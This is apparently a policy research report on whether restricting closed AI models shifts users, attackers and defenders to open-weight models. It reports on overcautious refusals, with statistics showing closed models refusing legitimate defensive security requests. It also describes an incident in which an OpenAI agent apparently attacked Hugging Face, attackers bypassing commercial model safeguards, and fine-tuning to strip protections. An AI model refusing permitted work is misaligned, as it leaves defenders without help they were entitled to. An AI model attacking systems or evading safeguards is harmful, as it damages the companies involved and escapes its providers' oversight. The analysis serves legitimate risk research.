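- Services often store their work on text they have already processed, so a repeated prompt costs less than its token count suggests.
- A chip gets through a prompt much faster than it writes an answer of the same length. The average OpenRouter request in late 2025 had more than 6,000 prompt tokens and about 400 answer tokens.
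- Models divide the same text into different numbers of tokens.
- The number of operations doesn't determine how many chips or how much electricity they need. An office server that sits idle all night still ties up its chips.

A more basic problem is that Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish the active size of their leading models, so we can estimate how much computing an open model gained but not how much the closed one lost. We can't infer active size from price either, because Li and colleagues found that models with similar active sizes can have quite different prices.

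### Scans for self-hosted models

Gateways and hosts have no record of models that people run for themselves, but researchers can find some of these models by scanning the internet. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports a joint search with the scanning company Censys for machines running Ollama, a free program for running open models locally. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the machine it is installed on, but changing one setting opens it to the internet. Over 293 days, the researchers found 175,108 exposed machines in 130 countries. A little over 30% were in China, according to The Hacker News (2026).

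Far fewer machines were in steady use. About 13%, or some 23,000, accounted for nearly 76% of all sightings, while 36% appeared only once.

Gomes argues that programs like Ollama let people run models outside the cloud and the monitoring it allows. The scan supports him only in part. Large cloud companies housed 32% of the exposed machines, and telecom and home networks another 32%. Some people who run their own model are therefore doing so in someone else's data centre, whose owner could at least switch the machine off. The researchers couldn't classify 16% of the machines in this way.

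Most of the exposed machines ran models too small to replace one like Fable 5. The most common models had between 8 and 14 billion parameters, and owners usually ran them in heavily compressed form. The findings came out in January 2026, five months before the suspension, so they can't show a response to it. A repeat of the scan could show one if it looked specifically for models of GLM-5.2's size.

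Even then, a scan would miss every machine whose owner had kept the default setting, as anyone trying to stay hidden would. The scan also doesn't measure how many tokens each machine handles. Strangers can use many of the exposed machines without permission, so a machine's user and owner may be in different countries.

OpenRouter's data have the opposite gap, because they leave out models that people run themselves. Small open models lost share on OpenRouter in 2025, but Aubakirova and colleagues point out that these are the models people most often run themselves. Their total use may have grown even as their share on OpenRouter fell.

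### Which models scientists use

Scientific papers usually name the models their authors used, so they provide a record of model use that doesn't depend on any gateway. In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched the full text of 21 million articles and used trained classifiers to separate models that authors had used from those they had only mentioned. This left 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026.

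Papers that rely on a single model family are the most informative because the researchers had to choose one. In the first half of 2026, 44.0% of these papers used an open-weight family, and Alibaba's Qwen alone accounted for 22.0%. Meta's Llama fell from 12.0% in 2025 to 8.6%.

Model choice varied strongly with where the authors worked. After adjusting for field and date, Dunivin estimates that 37.1% of papers with a Chinese affiliation used a Chinese open-weight model in 2026, compared with 9.2% of papers with no visible link to China. For other open-weight models, the figures were 15.0% and 18.5%, so a general preference for open-weight models can't alone explain the difference. Access may be part of the explanation, since OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in mainland China, but the study can't separate the effect of access from those of price, language or performance. The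 estimates also rest on incomplete records, since the main analysis had author countries for only 39.5% of the 2026 papers that used Qwen.

These figures show who uses open models, but not where the models run. A researcher in Stuttgart who used Qwen might have sent her data to Alibaba, rented a machine in Virginia or used her university's own cluster. Papers also appear months after the work they describe, so those published by June 2026 contain almost nothing about the reaction to the Fable 5 order.

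Billing records have a similar weakness. Asia's share of spending on OpenRouter rose from about 13% to 31% over the period that Aubakirova and colleagues studied, but that share is based on customers' billing addresses. A company in Singapore that paid to use a model running in Virginia would count towards Asia's share.

### Where the rentable chips are

Anyone who moves to a rented cloud needs a data centre with suitable chips, and relatively few countries have one. In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins listed every cloud region (a cluster of connected data centres in one area) of six large American and Chinese providers in October 2023. They then checked which regions offered any of five types of Nvidia graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models.

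They found 101 regions with these chips, in 30 countries. China had 27 and the United States had 22, which together is nearly as many as the other 28 countries combined. The United States had the better chips, and it had eight of the nine regions that offered the H100, then the most powerful. The researchers use "Compute North" for countries whose chips are suited to training models, "Compute South" for those whose chips are better suited to running them, and "Compute Desert" for those with no public cloud chips for AI.

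South Africa was the only African country where any of the six companies had a cloud region. If the developer in Nairobi lost access to Fable 5 and ran an open-weight model on a cloud machine rented from one of them, she would have control over the model, but her work would still run abroad.

A newer count by the same researchers found AI chips in 132 of 225 cloud regions, spread over 33 countries, 24 of which could train models, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. American companies ran 87 of these regions, Chinese companies 39 and European companies 6, The Decoder reports. In 2023, only 22 regions with AI chips were in the United States, so American companies must run many of theirs in other countries. A customer who moves work from Virginia to Frankfurt may therefore still rent from an American company that has to obey American orders.

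Both counts treat a region with a handful of chips the same as one with tens of thousands, so China's lead in the number of regions in 2023 doesn't mean it had more computing power. Cloud companies keep their chip numbers secret, and none of the ten experts whom Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed could or would provide them. OECD researchers now collect similar data automatically for smaller areas within each region, but they rank each area by the best chip on offer and don't know how many chips it has. The 2023 census also left out Google's own AI chips and private clusters, including those of specialist hosts.

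### Whether training moves too

The developer has already finished training an open model, so downloading it doesn't move that computing. The user can fine-tune the model herself, which takes little computing. Training needs about six operations per active parameter per token, because the computer also has to work out how to adjust each weight. Fine-tuning a model with 20 billion active parameters on 100 million tokens would therefore take about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than a three-thousandth of what the same model needs to process a trillion tokens. Hardware for fine-tuning is also more widespread than hardware for full training. About half of the regions with AI chips in 2023 offered nothing better than the V100, a 2017 chip that the OECD considers good enough for fine-tuning but not for training a model from scratch.

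Where developers train their next models could matter more for the location of computing than anything users did in June. The EU AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. GLM gained about 1.87 trillion prompt tokens a week on OpenRouter in June. Even if GLM-5.2 had 100 billion active parameters, that gain would have to last about 27 weeks to use as much computing as one training run at that threshold.

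Restrictions could change how much training happens and where. If they send customers to Chinese developers, the extra revenue could pay for more training in China. Closed developers that lose sales might train less, or they might carry on because they expect their own governments to become customers. An open release could also reduce training if firms adapt the published weights instead of training their own models.

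Nobody appears to have measured any of these effects. Gomes cites Epoch AI's estimate that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China about 15%. He adds that the infrastructure for advanced training is still becoming more concentrated even as running a model gets cheaper. These shares show where training could take place, but not whether a restriction or a release has changed them.

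### Records that would show where the work went

| Record | Who holds it | What it would show | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens by model, data centre, customer's country and hour, with stored text counted separately | Closed developers and hosts | Which services and buildings gained or lost work | Work on private machines |
| Bills for GPU time by region and customer | Cloud companies | Whether customers rented more chips after a restriction, and where | What the chips were doing |
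| How busy the chips were | Whoever runs the machines | Whether owners used their chips more or just bought more of them | Which model they ran |
| Chip deliveries by buyer and country | Chip makers and distributors | The most computing that private owners could do | How much they did |

The token records would be the most useful, but only if somebody matched customers across companies. Without that, a fall at Anthropic and a rise at a host in Frankfurt wouldn't show whether the same customers had moved, which is also the problem with the OpenRouter totals. Hosts would also need to report each model's active parameter count and any compression so that a researcher could work out how much computing the tokens took.

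Companies have good reasons not to publish these records. Li and colleagues withheld their raw request counts because the logs contained sensitive details of customers' operations. A regulator could require developers, hosts and cloud companies to give the data to an independent body, which would match the accounts and release only the totals. That would cover every route except a company's own servers and personal machines. To measure use on those machines, a researcher would have to recruit volunteers willing to have their tokens counted, and people who had moved to avoid being watched would be the least likely to agree.

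## Tracing where the risk moves

A company that switches its customer emails from Claude to GLM moves a lot of computing but almost no risk, while an extortionist who makes the same switch may move a great deal of risk with very little computing. Even with complete records of who ran which model and where, researchers couldn't tell whether an open-weight release had led to more harm, less harm, or the same harm by other means.

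### Six steps for judging marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a method for judging how much risk an open model adds beyond what people can already do with closed models, web searches and older software. The method adapts threat modelling, which computer-security teams use to work out who might attack a system and how. An analyst picks a specific misuse and goes through six steps. The table summarises the paper's analysis of two misuses.

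| Step | Automated searches for software flaws | Sexual images of real people, made without consent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat | Lone hackers, small groups or states look for flaws to attack | Individuals or online groups target people they know or public figures |
| 2. Describe the risk without open models | Attackers have long had automated search tools | People have long used photo editors and face-swapping software |
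| 3. Describe the defences without open models | Layered security, rewards for reporting flaws, and the same search tools | Online platforms can remove the images, but the software is widespread |
| 4. Look for evidence of added risk | No known case of malicious users succeeding with an open model | Several real incidents, and tools that non-experts can use |
| 5. Ask how easily defenders can adapt | AI helps defenders too, and they have better access to their own systems | Hard, because many of the models run on a phone or laptop |
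| 6. State the assumptions | Defenders keep up, and better models don't upset the balance | People will go on misusing models that are already public |

Kapoor and colleagues rated the marginal risk as low for flaw-finding and considerable for the images. Later evidence supports the rating for images. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. The flaw-finding rating, from February 2024, is now out of date. Kapoor and colleagues assumed that better models wouldn't much change the balance between attackers and defenders, but open models can now build some complete exploits. Anyone who quotes that rating today would need to repeat steps 4 to 6.

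The researchers also used the framework to assess seven earlier studies of misuse, each on a different threat, and found six of them incomplete. Four of the six, on phishing, cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons, offered no evidence that open models had added to the risk. The biological study, for instance, found that an open model could give accurate information about dangerous pathogens. But the same information was already on the internet, so the study didn't show that the model had made an attack more likely. Kapoor and colleagues consider these studies insufficient by themselves to establish that open models increase risk, but don't call them wrong.

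The framework doesn't determine whether a developer should release a model. It doesn't weigh benefits against risks, and it can't cover threats that nobody has thought of. It can also miss relocation, because step 4 measures the change in total risk. If 50 fraudsters leave a closed service for an open model and do the same damage as before, the marginal risk is zero, even though the closed service's provider can no longer monitor them.

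### What later work adds

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a "high-level consensus" that marginal risk is the right way to assess openness. It defines marginal risk as how far a release would "increase or decrease" a given risk, so marginal risk can be negative.

Tse and colleagues say that most evaluations still don't systematically compare a new open model with existing tools and closed models. OpenAI made this comparison before it released gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) explains that OpenAI's researchers gave the comparison more weight than in previous releases because they could do so little once the weights were public.

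"Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs" compares gpt-oss with closed and open baselines, and the estimate of marginal risk depends heavily on which baseline is used. The closed baseline is a version of OpenAI's o3 model that doesn't refuse requests, which gives an upper estimate of what an attacker could get out of o3 by evading its safeguards. Most attackers would get less, so this comparison probably makes the marginal risk of gpt-oss look too small. The open baseline consists of rival models without the hostile fine-tuning applied to gpt-oss. An attacker could fine-tune those models as well, so this comparison probably makes the marginal risk look too large.

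The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases in marginal risk can accumulate into a substantial one over a series of releases. Suppose a regulator accepts any release that raises a risk by less than 5% over what is already available, and ten developers in turn raise it by 3% each. Every release passes, but the risk ends up 34% higher than at the start. To catch this, the regulator would have to compare each model with what was available at a fixed earlier date, as well as with the latest alternatives.

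Tse and colleagues argue that comparing models on the day of release doesn't settle the matter either, because users can later fine-tune the model and weaken its protections. They want developers to agree in advance on events that trigger a new comparison. Developers could still use the result to warn defenders and inform the next release.

### Attempts, stops, successes and damage

Marginal risk is easier to estimate after breaking it into parts. For each route that a malicious person might take, such as a closed service or an open model at home, the expected harm depends on how many people try, how often somebody stops them, how often the rest succeed and how much damage a success does:

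$$H = \sum_{r} A_r \times (1 - d_r) \times s_r \times h_r$$

Here A_r is the number of attempts by route r, d_r is the chance that the model's operator stops an attempt, s_r is the chance that an attempt succeeds if the operator doesn't stop it, and h_r is the damage from each success. The value of s_r already allows for the victim's own defences.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people make 1,000 attempts to cause harm using a monitored service. The provider stops 80% of them and 5% of the rest succeed, so 10 attempts, or 1% of the total, cause harm. Then a developer releases an open-weight model. Of the original attempts, 300 move to it, and people who would not otherwise have tried make 200 new ones. Nobody monitors the open-weight model, so the success rate of these 500 attempts depends only on how capable it is.

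| | Harms on the monitored service | Harms on the open route | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the release | 1,000 × 1% = 10 | None | 10 |
| After, if 2% succeed on the open route | 700 × 1% = 7 | 500 × 2% = 10 | 17 |
| After, if 0.5% succeed on the open route | 700 × 1% = 7 | 500 × 0.5% = 2.5 | 9.5 |

In the last two rows, the same people switch to the open model, but harm rises by 70% when that model has a 2% success rate and falls by 5% when the rate is 0.5%. Although the closed model gives a 5% chance of success to anyone the provider doesn't stop, attackers do better with the 2% open model because nobody is trying to stop them. The 0.5% model is so weak that people who leave the monitored service do less damage than if they had stayed.

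Restricting access leaves the total unchanged when 0.6% of attempts on the open route succeed. As open models catch up with closed ones, restriction can therefore go from lowering the total to raising it, even if nobody's choices change. An estimate of marginal risk made when open models were poor may be wrong a year later, even if it was accurate at the time.

The release affects total harm by moving existing attempts and by creating new ones. In the 2% case, the 300 attempts that moved cause 6 harms, 3 more than before, and the 200 new attempts add another 4. In the 0.5% case, the attempts that moved cause 1.5 fewer harms than before, and the new ones add 1.

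The example assumes that people who switch are typical of the service's users, but they may well be more skilled. If the 300 attempts that moved already had a 2% success rate on the monitored service, they accounted for 6 of the original 10 harms, and moving did not raise their success rate. The total after the release would then be 14 instead of 17, and new attempts would account for the entire increase from 10.

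The damage from each successful attack may also differ between the two routes. In the 0.5% case, the release does more harm than good if a success on the open route does over 20% more damage than one on the monitored service. That could happen if the provider often notices an attack it first missed and closes the account before the attacker can do more. Nobody seems to have measured this difference, and the evidence on the other parts of the formula is uneven.

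### What is known about malicious users' choices

Most of the evidence on whether attackers switch to open models comes from security companies that read criminal forums and investigate break-ins. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) describes the use of self-hosted open models as "growing but still limited in practice". Forum members of all skill levels wanted to run their own models to avoid moderation, bans and surveillance, but most struggled. They complained that the models made things up, and they estimated that a good set-up cost between $5,000 and $50,000. One seller of attack tools called local models "more of a burden than something productive".

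These people had strong reasons to leave commercial services, but many stayed and told each other which providers were least strict, rather than moving to their own hardware. If that is typical, when one closed provider restricts access, malicious users may mostly move to another, which can still monitor and ban them.

Other companies have reported similar findings. Google reported in February 2026 that some underground services claim to run independent models but rely on commercial ones whose safeguards the sellers have bypassed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds* describes one advertised as private and self-hosted. Google found that it ran on several third-party and commercial products, including Google's Gemini. Its customers may have wrongly thought they were avoiding the big providers.

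Criminal forums mentioned ChatGPT 550% more often than any other model, according to CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026). Cyber Daily ranks the next four as Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek and Claude. Of the five, only DeepSeek is best known for open weights, but it also sells a hosted service, so a mention of it doesn't necessarily mean that anyone downloaded the model. Mentions are also a weak measure of use, because ChatGPT is the AI service that most law-abiding people would name first too, and a forum member may mention it only to complain that it refused a request.

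Unlike ordinary customers, attackers can also use somebody else's access. An August report by CrowdStrike (2026) describes attackers abusing companies' AI models, including one campaign that sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes. If the victim's model is closed, the computing stays on the provider's machines, under a legitimate customer's name. A study of switching that left out stolen access would overestimate how many attackers need open weights.

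All of this evidence may be out of date. CrowdStrike's forum counts are from a report on 2025, and Check Point Research finished collecting its evidence about four months before Z.ai released GLM-5.2. Some of the models tried by the forum members it studied were small and already old. Since then, open models have become much better at hacking. In Transmit Security's *Which Open-Source AI Models Are Cybercriminals Most Likely to Use?*, Mickey Boodaei predicts that mainstream closed services will stay the most popular and that more sophisticated groups will also use the largest open models. But he rates the models by what they can do and how hard they are to run, not by observed crimes.

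### Why a fall in detected misuse is hard to interpret

A closed provider can search its own logs for misuse, but it sees very little of what people do with other companies' models and nothing of what they do on their own machines. If it detects less misuse after access is restricted or an open-weight model is released, misuse may have fallen, or the same people may have switched to models it can't monitor.

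In the worked example, the provider stopped 800 attempts before the release and 560 afterwards, a fall of 30%, while total attempts rose by 20%. The provider's figures are the same whether harm rose to 17 or fell to 9.5, because they contain no information about the open route. A provider could therefore honestly but mistakenly report the fall as a success for its safety programme.

The bias also affects claims about which models criminals prefer. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in May, draws on Gemini, the group's own research and Mandiant, Google's business investigating break-ins for customers. An underground service built on Gemini is among the easiest for Google to expose, because its requests pass through Google's machines. A service that ran its own model would leave nothing in Gemini's records. Google's discovery therefore shows that some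 supposedly private services don't run their own models, but it can't show what share of them don't. Mandiant's investigations depend less on activity on Gemini because they start from the victim.

But starting from the victim may not reveal which model was used. After the July break-in, Hugging Face had a detailed log of the attack but couldn't tell whether the attacker had used a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an open one. The public found out only when OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible. If the attacker had used downloaded weights, no provider would have had logs to check. Transmit Security mentions a similar case from the same month, when the security company Sysdig studied what it believed was an AI-driven extortion operation but couldn't identify the model.

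Investigators can even fail to notice that AI was involved. Check Point Research at first thought that VoidLink, a sophisticated piece of malware, came from a coordinated team. A single developer had produced its 88,000 lines of code in under a week, using a commercial AI coding tool. The researchers learned this only because he had left some of his working files exposed. They add that the most capable attackers leave far fewer traces on open forums. Their evidence on self-hosting therefore comes mainly from less skilled attackers, who have the most trouble running a large model. Check Point (2026) says in a summary of the findings that the true extent of skilled attackers' AI use is "almost certainly underestimated". That doesn't establish that skilled attackers use open models, since VoidLink's developer didn't.

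Commercial interests complicate matters further, because companies that sell protection against AI-driven attacks benefit when customers worry about them. SiliconANGLE's *Google warns attackers are wiring AI directly into live cyberattacks* (2026) quotes Ilia Kolochenko, who runs the security firm ImmuniWeb, dismissing Google's February report as poorly organised publicity for its AI. He also pointed out that admitting to the misuse of Gemini could expose Google to legal claims. That legal risk makes the admission somewhat more believable, as a company has little reason to invent misuse of its own product. Google also said that attackers mostly used AI to assist human operators, not to replace them, which is a less alarming claim than it could have made.

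Counts of detected misuse can also mislead in the other direction, rising when a provider installs a better detector even if misuse is constant. Measuring harms, such as successful break-ins or fraud losses, would avoid both problems because it doesn't depend on anybody monitoring the model. But harms change for many other reasons, and a total for all attacks wouldn't show how many involved open-weight models.

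### Two trials of how much AI helps

Forum posts and provider logs are poor evidence of the chance of success. Researchers can measure it in randomised trials by giving some people AI and others none, then setting both groups the same task. The difference between the groups' results is called uplift. Two recent trials, one on hacking and one on laboratory biology, are large enough to be informative.

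*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the hacking trial, which the research organisation RAND ran for AISI. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted cybersecurity challenges. Half could use leading closed models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, and the other half had no AI. The challenges included three complete attacks, each made up of a chain of steps.

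Access to AI made no statistically significant difference to most completion rates. Nearly everyone failed the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, but that result wasn't statistically significant either.

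AI helped novices most with the opening questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues think it gave them some basic skills, or the motivation to continue, rather than improving every later step. If they are right, AI may mainly increase the number of unskilled people who attempt attacks. In the worked example, that would mean more than 200 new attempts without a higher success rate.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with practical laboratory work. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that model how a scientist makes a virus from its genetic sequence. Of these, 77 could use the internet and closed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 could use the internet but not AI. The staff who judged the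 results didn't know who was in which group.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), a difference far too small to support a conclusion. The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3%), but the gap narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further on 21 of the 22 steps tracked. When the researchers pooled the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times.

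The trial was too small to rule out a real effect on the main result. Before it began, the researchers assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish the core tasks. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It does show that excellent scores on written biology tests hadn't turned into comparable skill in the laboratory. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

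### Why neither trial measures substitution

Both trials compared closed AI with no AI. The marginal risk of an open release depends instead on how much better people do with the open model than with the best alternative they still have, such as another closed service or an older tool. Suppose 10% of novices succeed at some task without AI and 15% succeed with an open model. If 14% would succeed with another closed service that rarely refuses, the release adds one percentage point rather than five.

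A third group with an open model would have helped, but wouldn't have been enough. The organisers gave each participant a set of tools, so they couldn't observe which tool people choose after a refusal. They also recruited people to make the attempts, so the results don't measure how many would have tried unprompted. The participants were paid volunteers in a supervised laboratory, so they didn't have to worry about the police.

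In the hacking trial, half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request at some point, and 40% of those (a fifth of everyone with AI) needed at least three follow-up messages. This suggests that refusals slow people down, which may be enough to put off an impatient attacker. In the real world, some of the people who were refused would have tried an open model, but the trial didn't offer one.

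Hong and colleagues used closed models with the safety classifiers turned off, which is fairly close to running an open model of the same ability on a private machine. Their results tentatively suggest that an open model no better than the closed models of mid-2025 would have given novices about the same modest help in the laboratory. This is less reassuring now because the best open models have passed that level in general ability, and nobody has published a trial of the same kind with newer models.

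Differences as small as those in the worked example would be hard to detect in any trial. A trial would need roughly 2,300 people in each group to distinguish a 2% success rate from a 1% one by the usual statistical standards. Researchers can make a trial more sensitive by studying intermediate steps that more people complete, as Hong and colleagues did with their 22 steps, but they must then assume that progress on those steps leads to more completed attacks.

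### Defenders who turn to open models

The accounts of misuse leave out people whom closed models refuse by mistake. The best-documented case is still Hugging Face's investigation of the July break-in, where Anthropic's models refused much of the work, as Forlini reported. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the technical account Hugging Face's staff published later. The staff recovered about 17,600 of the attacker's actions over four and a half days and used open models, mainly GLM-5.2, to decipher most of the material the attacker had encrypted.

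OpenAI partly corroborated this story, though it had no obvious interest in promoting a Chinese competitor. It confirmed that Hugging Face was already using open models to reconstruct the attack when the two companies' security teams made contact. Hugging Face itself said the episode wasn't an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

Refusals of this kind are fairly common, at least with older models. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 legitimate requests that students made while defending live computer systems in an American competition. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of them, GPT-4o refused 10.2%, and Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 refused 6.6%. The models refused more than a third of requests to analyse malware and 43.8% of requests to strengthen a system against attack.

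Wording had a large effect on refusals. Requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload" were refused 2.72 times as often as comparable ones without them. Students who said they had permission were refused 21.8% of the time, compared with 11.6% for the rest. This could partly be because people mention their permission when a request sounds dangerous. But when the researchers removed the claims of permission from the same requests, the rate fell to 13.7%. A model can't check such a claim, and attackers also make it.

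These models date from 2024, so the exact rates probably don't apply to current ones. One result already looks out of date. The models refused none of the students' requests for help with logs, but two years later closed services blocked Hugging Face's attempts at log analysis. The students may have pasted in harmless logs, while Hugging Face's were full of real attack commands. Or providers may have tightened their filters as their models got better at hacking.

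The researchers also counted refusals, not whether students switched models. A student who met a refusal could rephrase the question, do the work by hand or try another model, and the researchers didn't record which. Llama's lower refusal rate is a reason for defenders to switch but not evidence that they did. Even an unmodified open model refused one legitimate request in fifteen, though a defender who runs the weights herself can remove those refusals by fine-tuning. Campbell and colleagues argue that refusals hurt defenders more than attackers, who can pick a model with no safeguards. The forum evidence suggests that many attackers were still using commercial models despite their safeguards in early 2026, so defenders' disadvantage was probably smaller than this argument implies.

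The calculation should include defenders' use of open models as well as attackers'. If it helps defenders fix flaws or spot intruders, it lowers the success rate on every route, including the closed one. In the worked example with 17 harms, defenders would have to cut all success rates by about 41% to bring the total back to 10. In the case with 9.5 harms, any improvement in defence would lower the total further. Defenders can also reduce the damage from a successful attack, which is a different part of the formula. Hugging Face's investigation came too late to prevent the break-in, but it showed which credentials the attacker had touched, so the company could replace them before anyone used them again.

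The benefit of releasing GLM-5.2, like the risk, should be measured against what would have happened without it. Hugging Face could have tried an older open model, persuaded a closed provider to lift its filters, or done the analysis by hand over several days. Only the improvement over the best of these alternatives counts as a benefit of the release. Saving a few days could matter a great deal to a company with stolen credentials in circulation.

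## Judging what sandboxes and vetted access change

Hugging Face used an open model to investigate a break-in at the company because safety filters had blocked its requests to closed models. Anthropic and OpenAI both run programmes that relax such filters for security workers who verify their identity, and Gomes expects supervised services to keep many of the users whom restriction would drive away. Nobody appears to have measured whether they keep these users. For now, the best evidence is in the programmes' terms, which set out who gets in, how long it takes and what users have to give up.

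### Gomes's three regimes

Gomes's paper, from April 2026, compares three policies:

1. If a government or developer restricts access and offers nothing in its place, demand moves to unapproved tools, foreign providers and smuggled chips, and authorities see less than before.
2. If users can turn to a supervised alternative, such as a monitored cloud service at a subsidised price, more of their activity stays where somebody can audit it. People who want to escape oversight still leave.
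3. If developers publish weights and chip makers build controls into the hardware, anyone can have the model and authorities can still check how people run it. Gomes prefers this policy.

A supervised alternative helps only if the people shut out by the restriction want the capability enough to look elsewhere and prefer the supervised service to an open model. Somebody must also read the logs and act on them, because unread logs don't make the activity safer.

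Gomes accepts that restriction can reduce real risks, especially from extreme capabilities, but says that displacement may offset the gain. That is hard to dispute, but a regulator needs to know how large the displacement is, and his evidence doesn't measure it.

The smuggled chips and the survey about banned AI tools are evidence that people get around rules, not that they switch from closed models to open ones. Gomes also notes that Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, but many are small variants of other models, and the total might have grown as fast without any restriction.

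The survey could have tested the value of a supervised alternative by comparing companies that provided an approved AI tool with companies that only banned unapproved ones. If staff broke the rules less often at the first group, that would support Gomes's view, but the figure he cites doesn't separate the two. His conclusion also lists customers moving to foreign services ("cross-border API substitution") among the signs of displacement, but the paper gives no figures for it.

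The case for hardware controls is more speculative because most of the hardware doesn't exist yet. Gomes proposes three starting rules. Chips would keep a signed record of every training run above a certain size. The most capable models would run only on approved machines, to prevent unauthorised copying. Chips would also report regularly to a licensing body and lose some functions if they missed a report. In principle, these rules could reach people no sandbox can, since somebody running a model at home would still be using a governed chip.

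However, the record of training runs would not capture the fine-tuning that removes a model's safeguards, which Gomes himself notes takes hardly any computing. A model that runs only on approved machines is also no longer open-weight in the usual sense. Chips already in use would stay outside the system for years, and people could run today's open models on them. Gomes compares the transition to the phase-out of leaded petrol, which also took years. He also warns that overly detailed rules could push users towards ungoverned alternatives, which is the displacement he wants to prevent.

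### The programmes on offer in 2026

Anthropic at first selected the organisations that could use its Mythos models, through Project Glasswing. On 2 June it added 150 organisations in fields such as power and healthcare, bringing the total to about 200, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Since October, security workers have been able to apply for Mythos access through the company's Cyber Verification Program, which has three tiers. OpenAI's trusted-access scheme is now called Daybreak and has two tiers, Blue and Red. The table shows the terms of these schemes in late November and early December 2026, and the terms of the EU's regulatory sandboxes under the 2024 text of the AI Act.

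| Programme | Who can apply | Time to a decision | What the operator keeps | What stays forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations, and individuals on a paid plan | Target of two days | Requests and answers, for 30 days by default on Mythos models | Extortion, election interference, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations that test systems by attacking them, with up to 75 users | Target of two weeks, currently longer | The same | The same |
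| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations that test critical systems such as power grids, with up to 25 users | No target | The same | The same |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations, and adults on a paid plan | No target given | Depends on the customer's contract, with no exemption from data retention by default | Work on systems without permission, resale of access |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations only | No target given | The same | The same |
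| EU regulatory sandbox | Companies developing an AI system | Up to three months | Test records, including logs of reused personal data | Uses that the Act bans |

Higher tiers require more proof. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, an individual applying for Defense Access needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A testing firm applying for Red Team Access needs evidence such as a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for finding a flaw. A small firm without such evidence can still apply if it has been registered for at least a year, employs two certified testers and can document recent work. A firm founded six months ago by two excellent testers might therefore not qualify. The US government helps review every application for Specialized Access.

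Some organisations may be ineligible however good their evidence is. In an October version of the same page, Anthropic said it considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that somebody could compel the applicant to hand over access. It also takes a more cautious approach to firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These rules may be sensible, but they mean a refusal doesn't imply bad intentions. A rejected firm may be willing to work under supervision and still be left with only open models.

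The two companies also offer individuals different access. Anthropic includes Mythos 5.2, its most capable model for cybersecurity, in the Defense tier. OpenAI offers individuals only Blue, which reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol but not on the stronger Astra models. An independent researcher who wants the best model for analysing malware might therefore leave OpenAI for Anthropic. OpenAI's programme would lose a user, but her work would still run on a monitored, closed service.

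Research access is narrower. Biologists can apply to use Mythos 5.2 through a separate Life Sciences Verification Program, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Independent security researchers use the ordinary individual tiers. Neither route helps people who work outside security and biology. A music start-up or a programmer in Nairobi couldn't have used these programmes to keep Fable 5 when Anthropic took it offline in June, and people with ordinary needs probably accounted for most of the traffic in that month's figures. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* proposes a broader scheme that would offer identified users hosted access or gated downloads for research, development and business, but no regulator has adopted it.

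Regulatory sandboxes don't supply a model, so they can't directly replace one that a user has lost. A three-month wait would also be too long for most people who have just lost a tool. Under Articles 57 to 59 of the AI Act, participation is normally free for small firms, and the supervising authority can stop the work if serious risks appear. A company that follows the sandbox plan in good faith won't face administrative fines, but it remains liable for any damage it causes.

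### What might keep a user from switching

The security researcher who finds a suspicious program on a client's server would need two approvals from Anthropic, one for work on an organisation's own systems and another for work for clients. If her firm applied that morning and Anthropic met its targets, she would wait two days for the first decision and about another week for the second. OpenAI would be no quicker, because its *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* excludes "externally offered security services" and her firm would have to look into a separate scheme for partners. She could probably have an open model running the same day on a rented machine or through a host.

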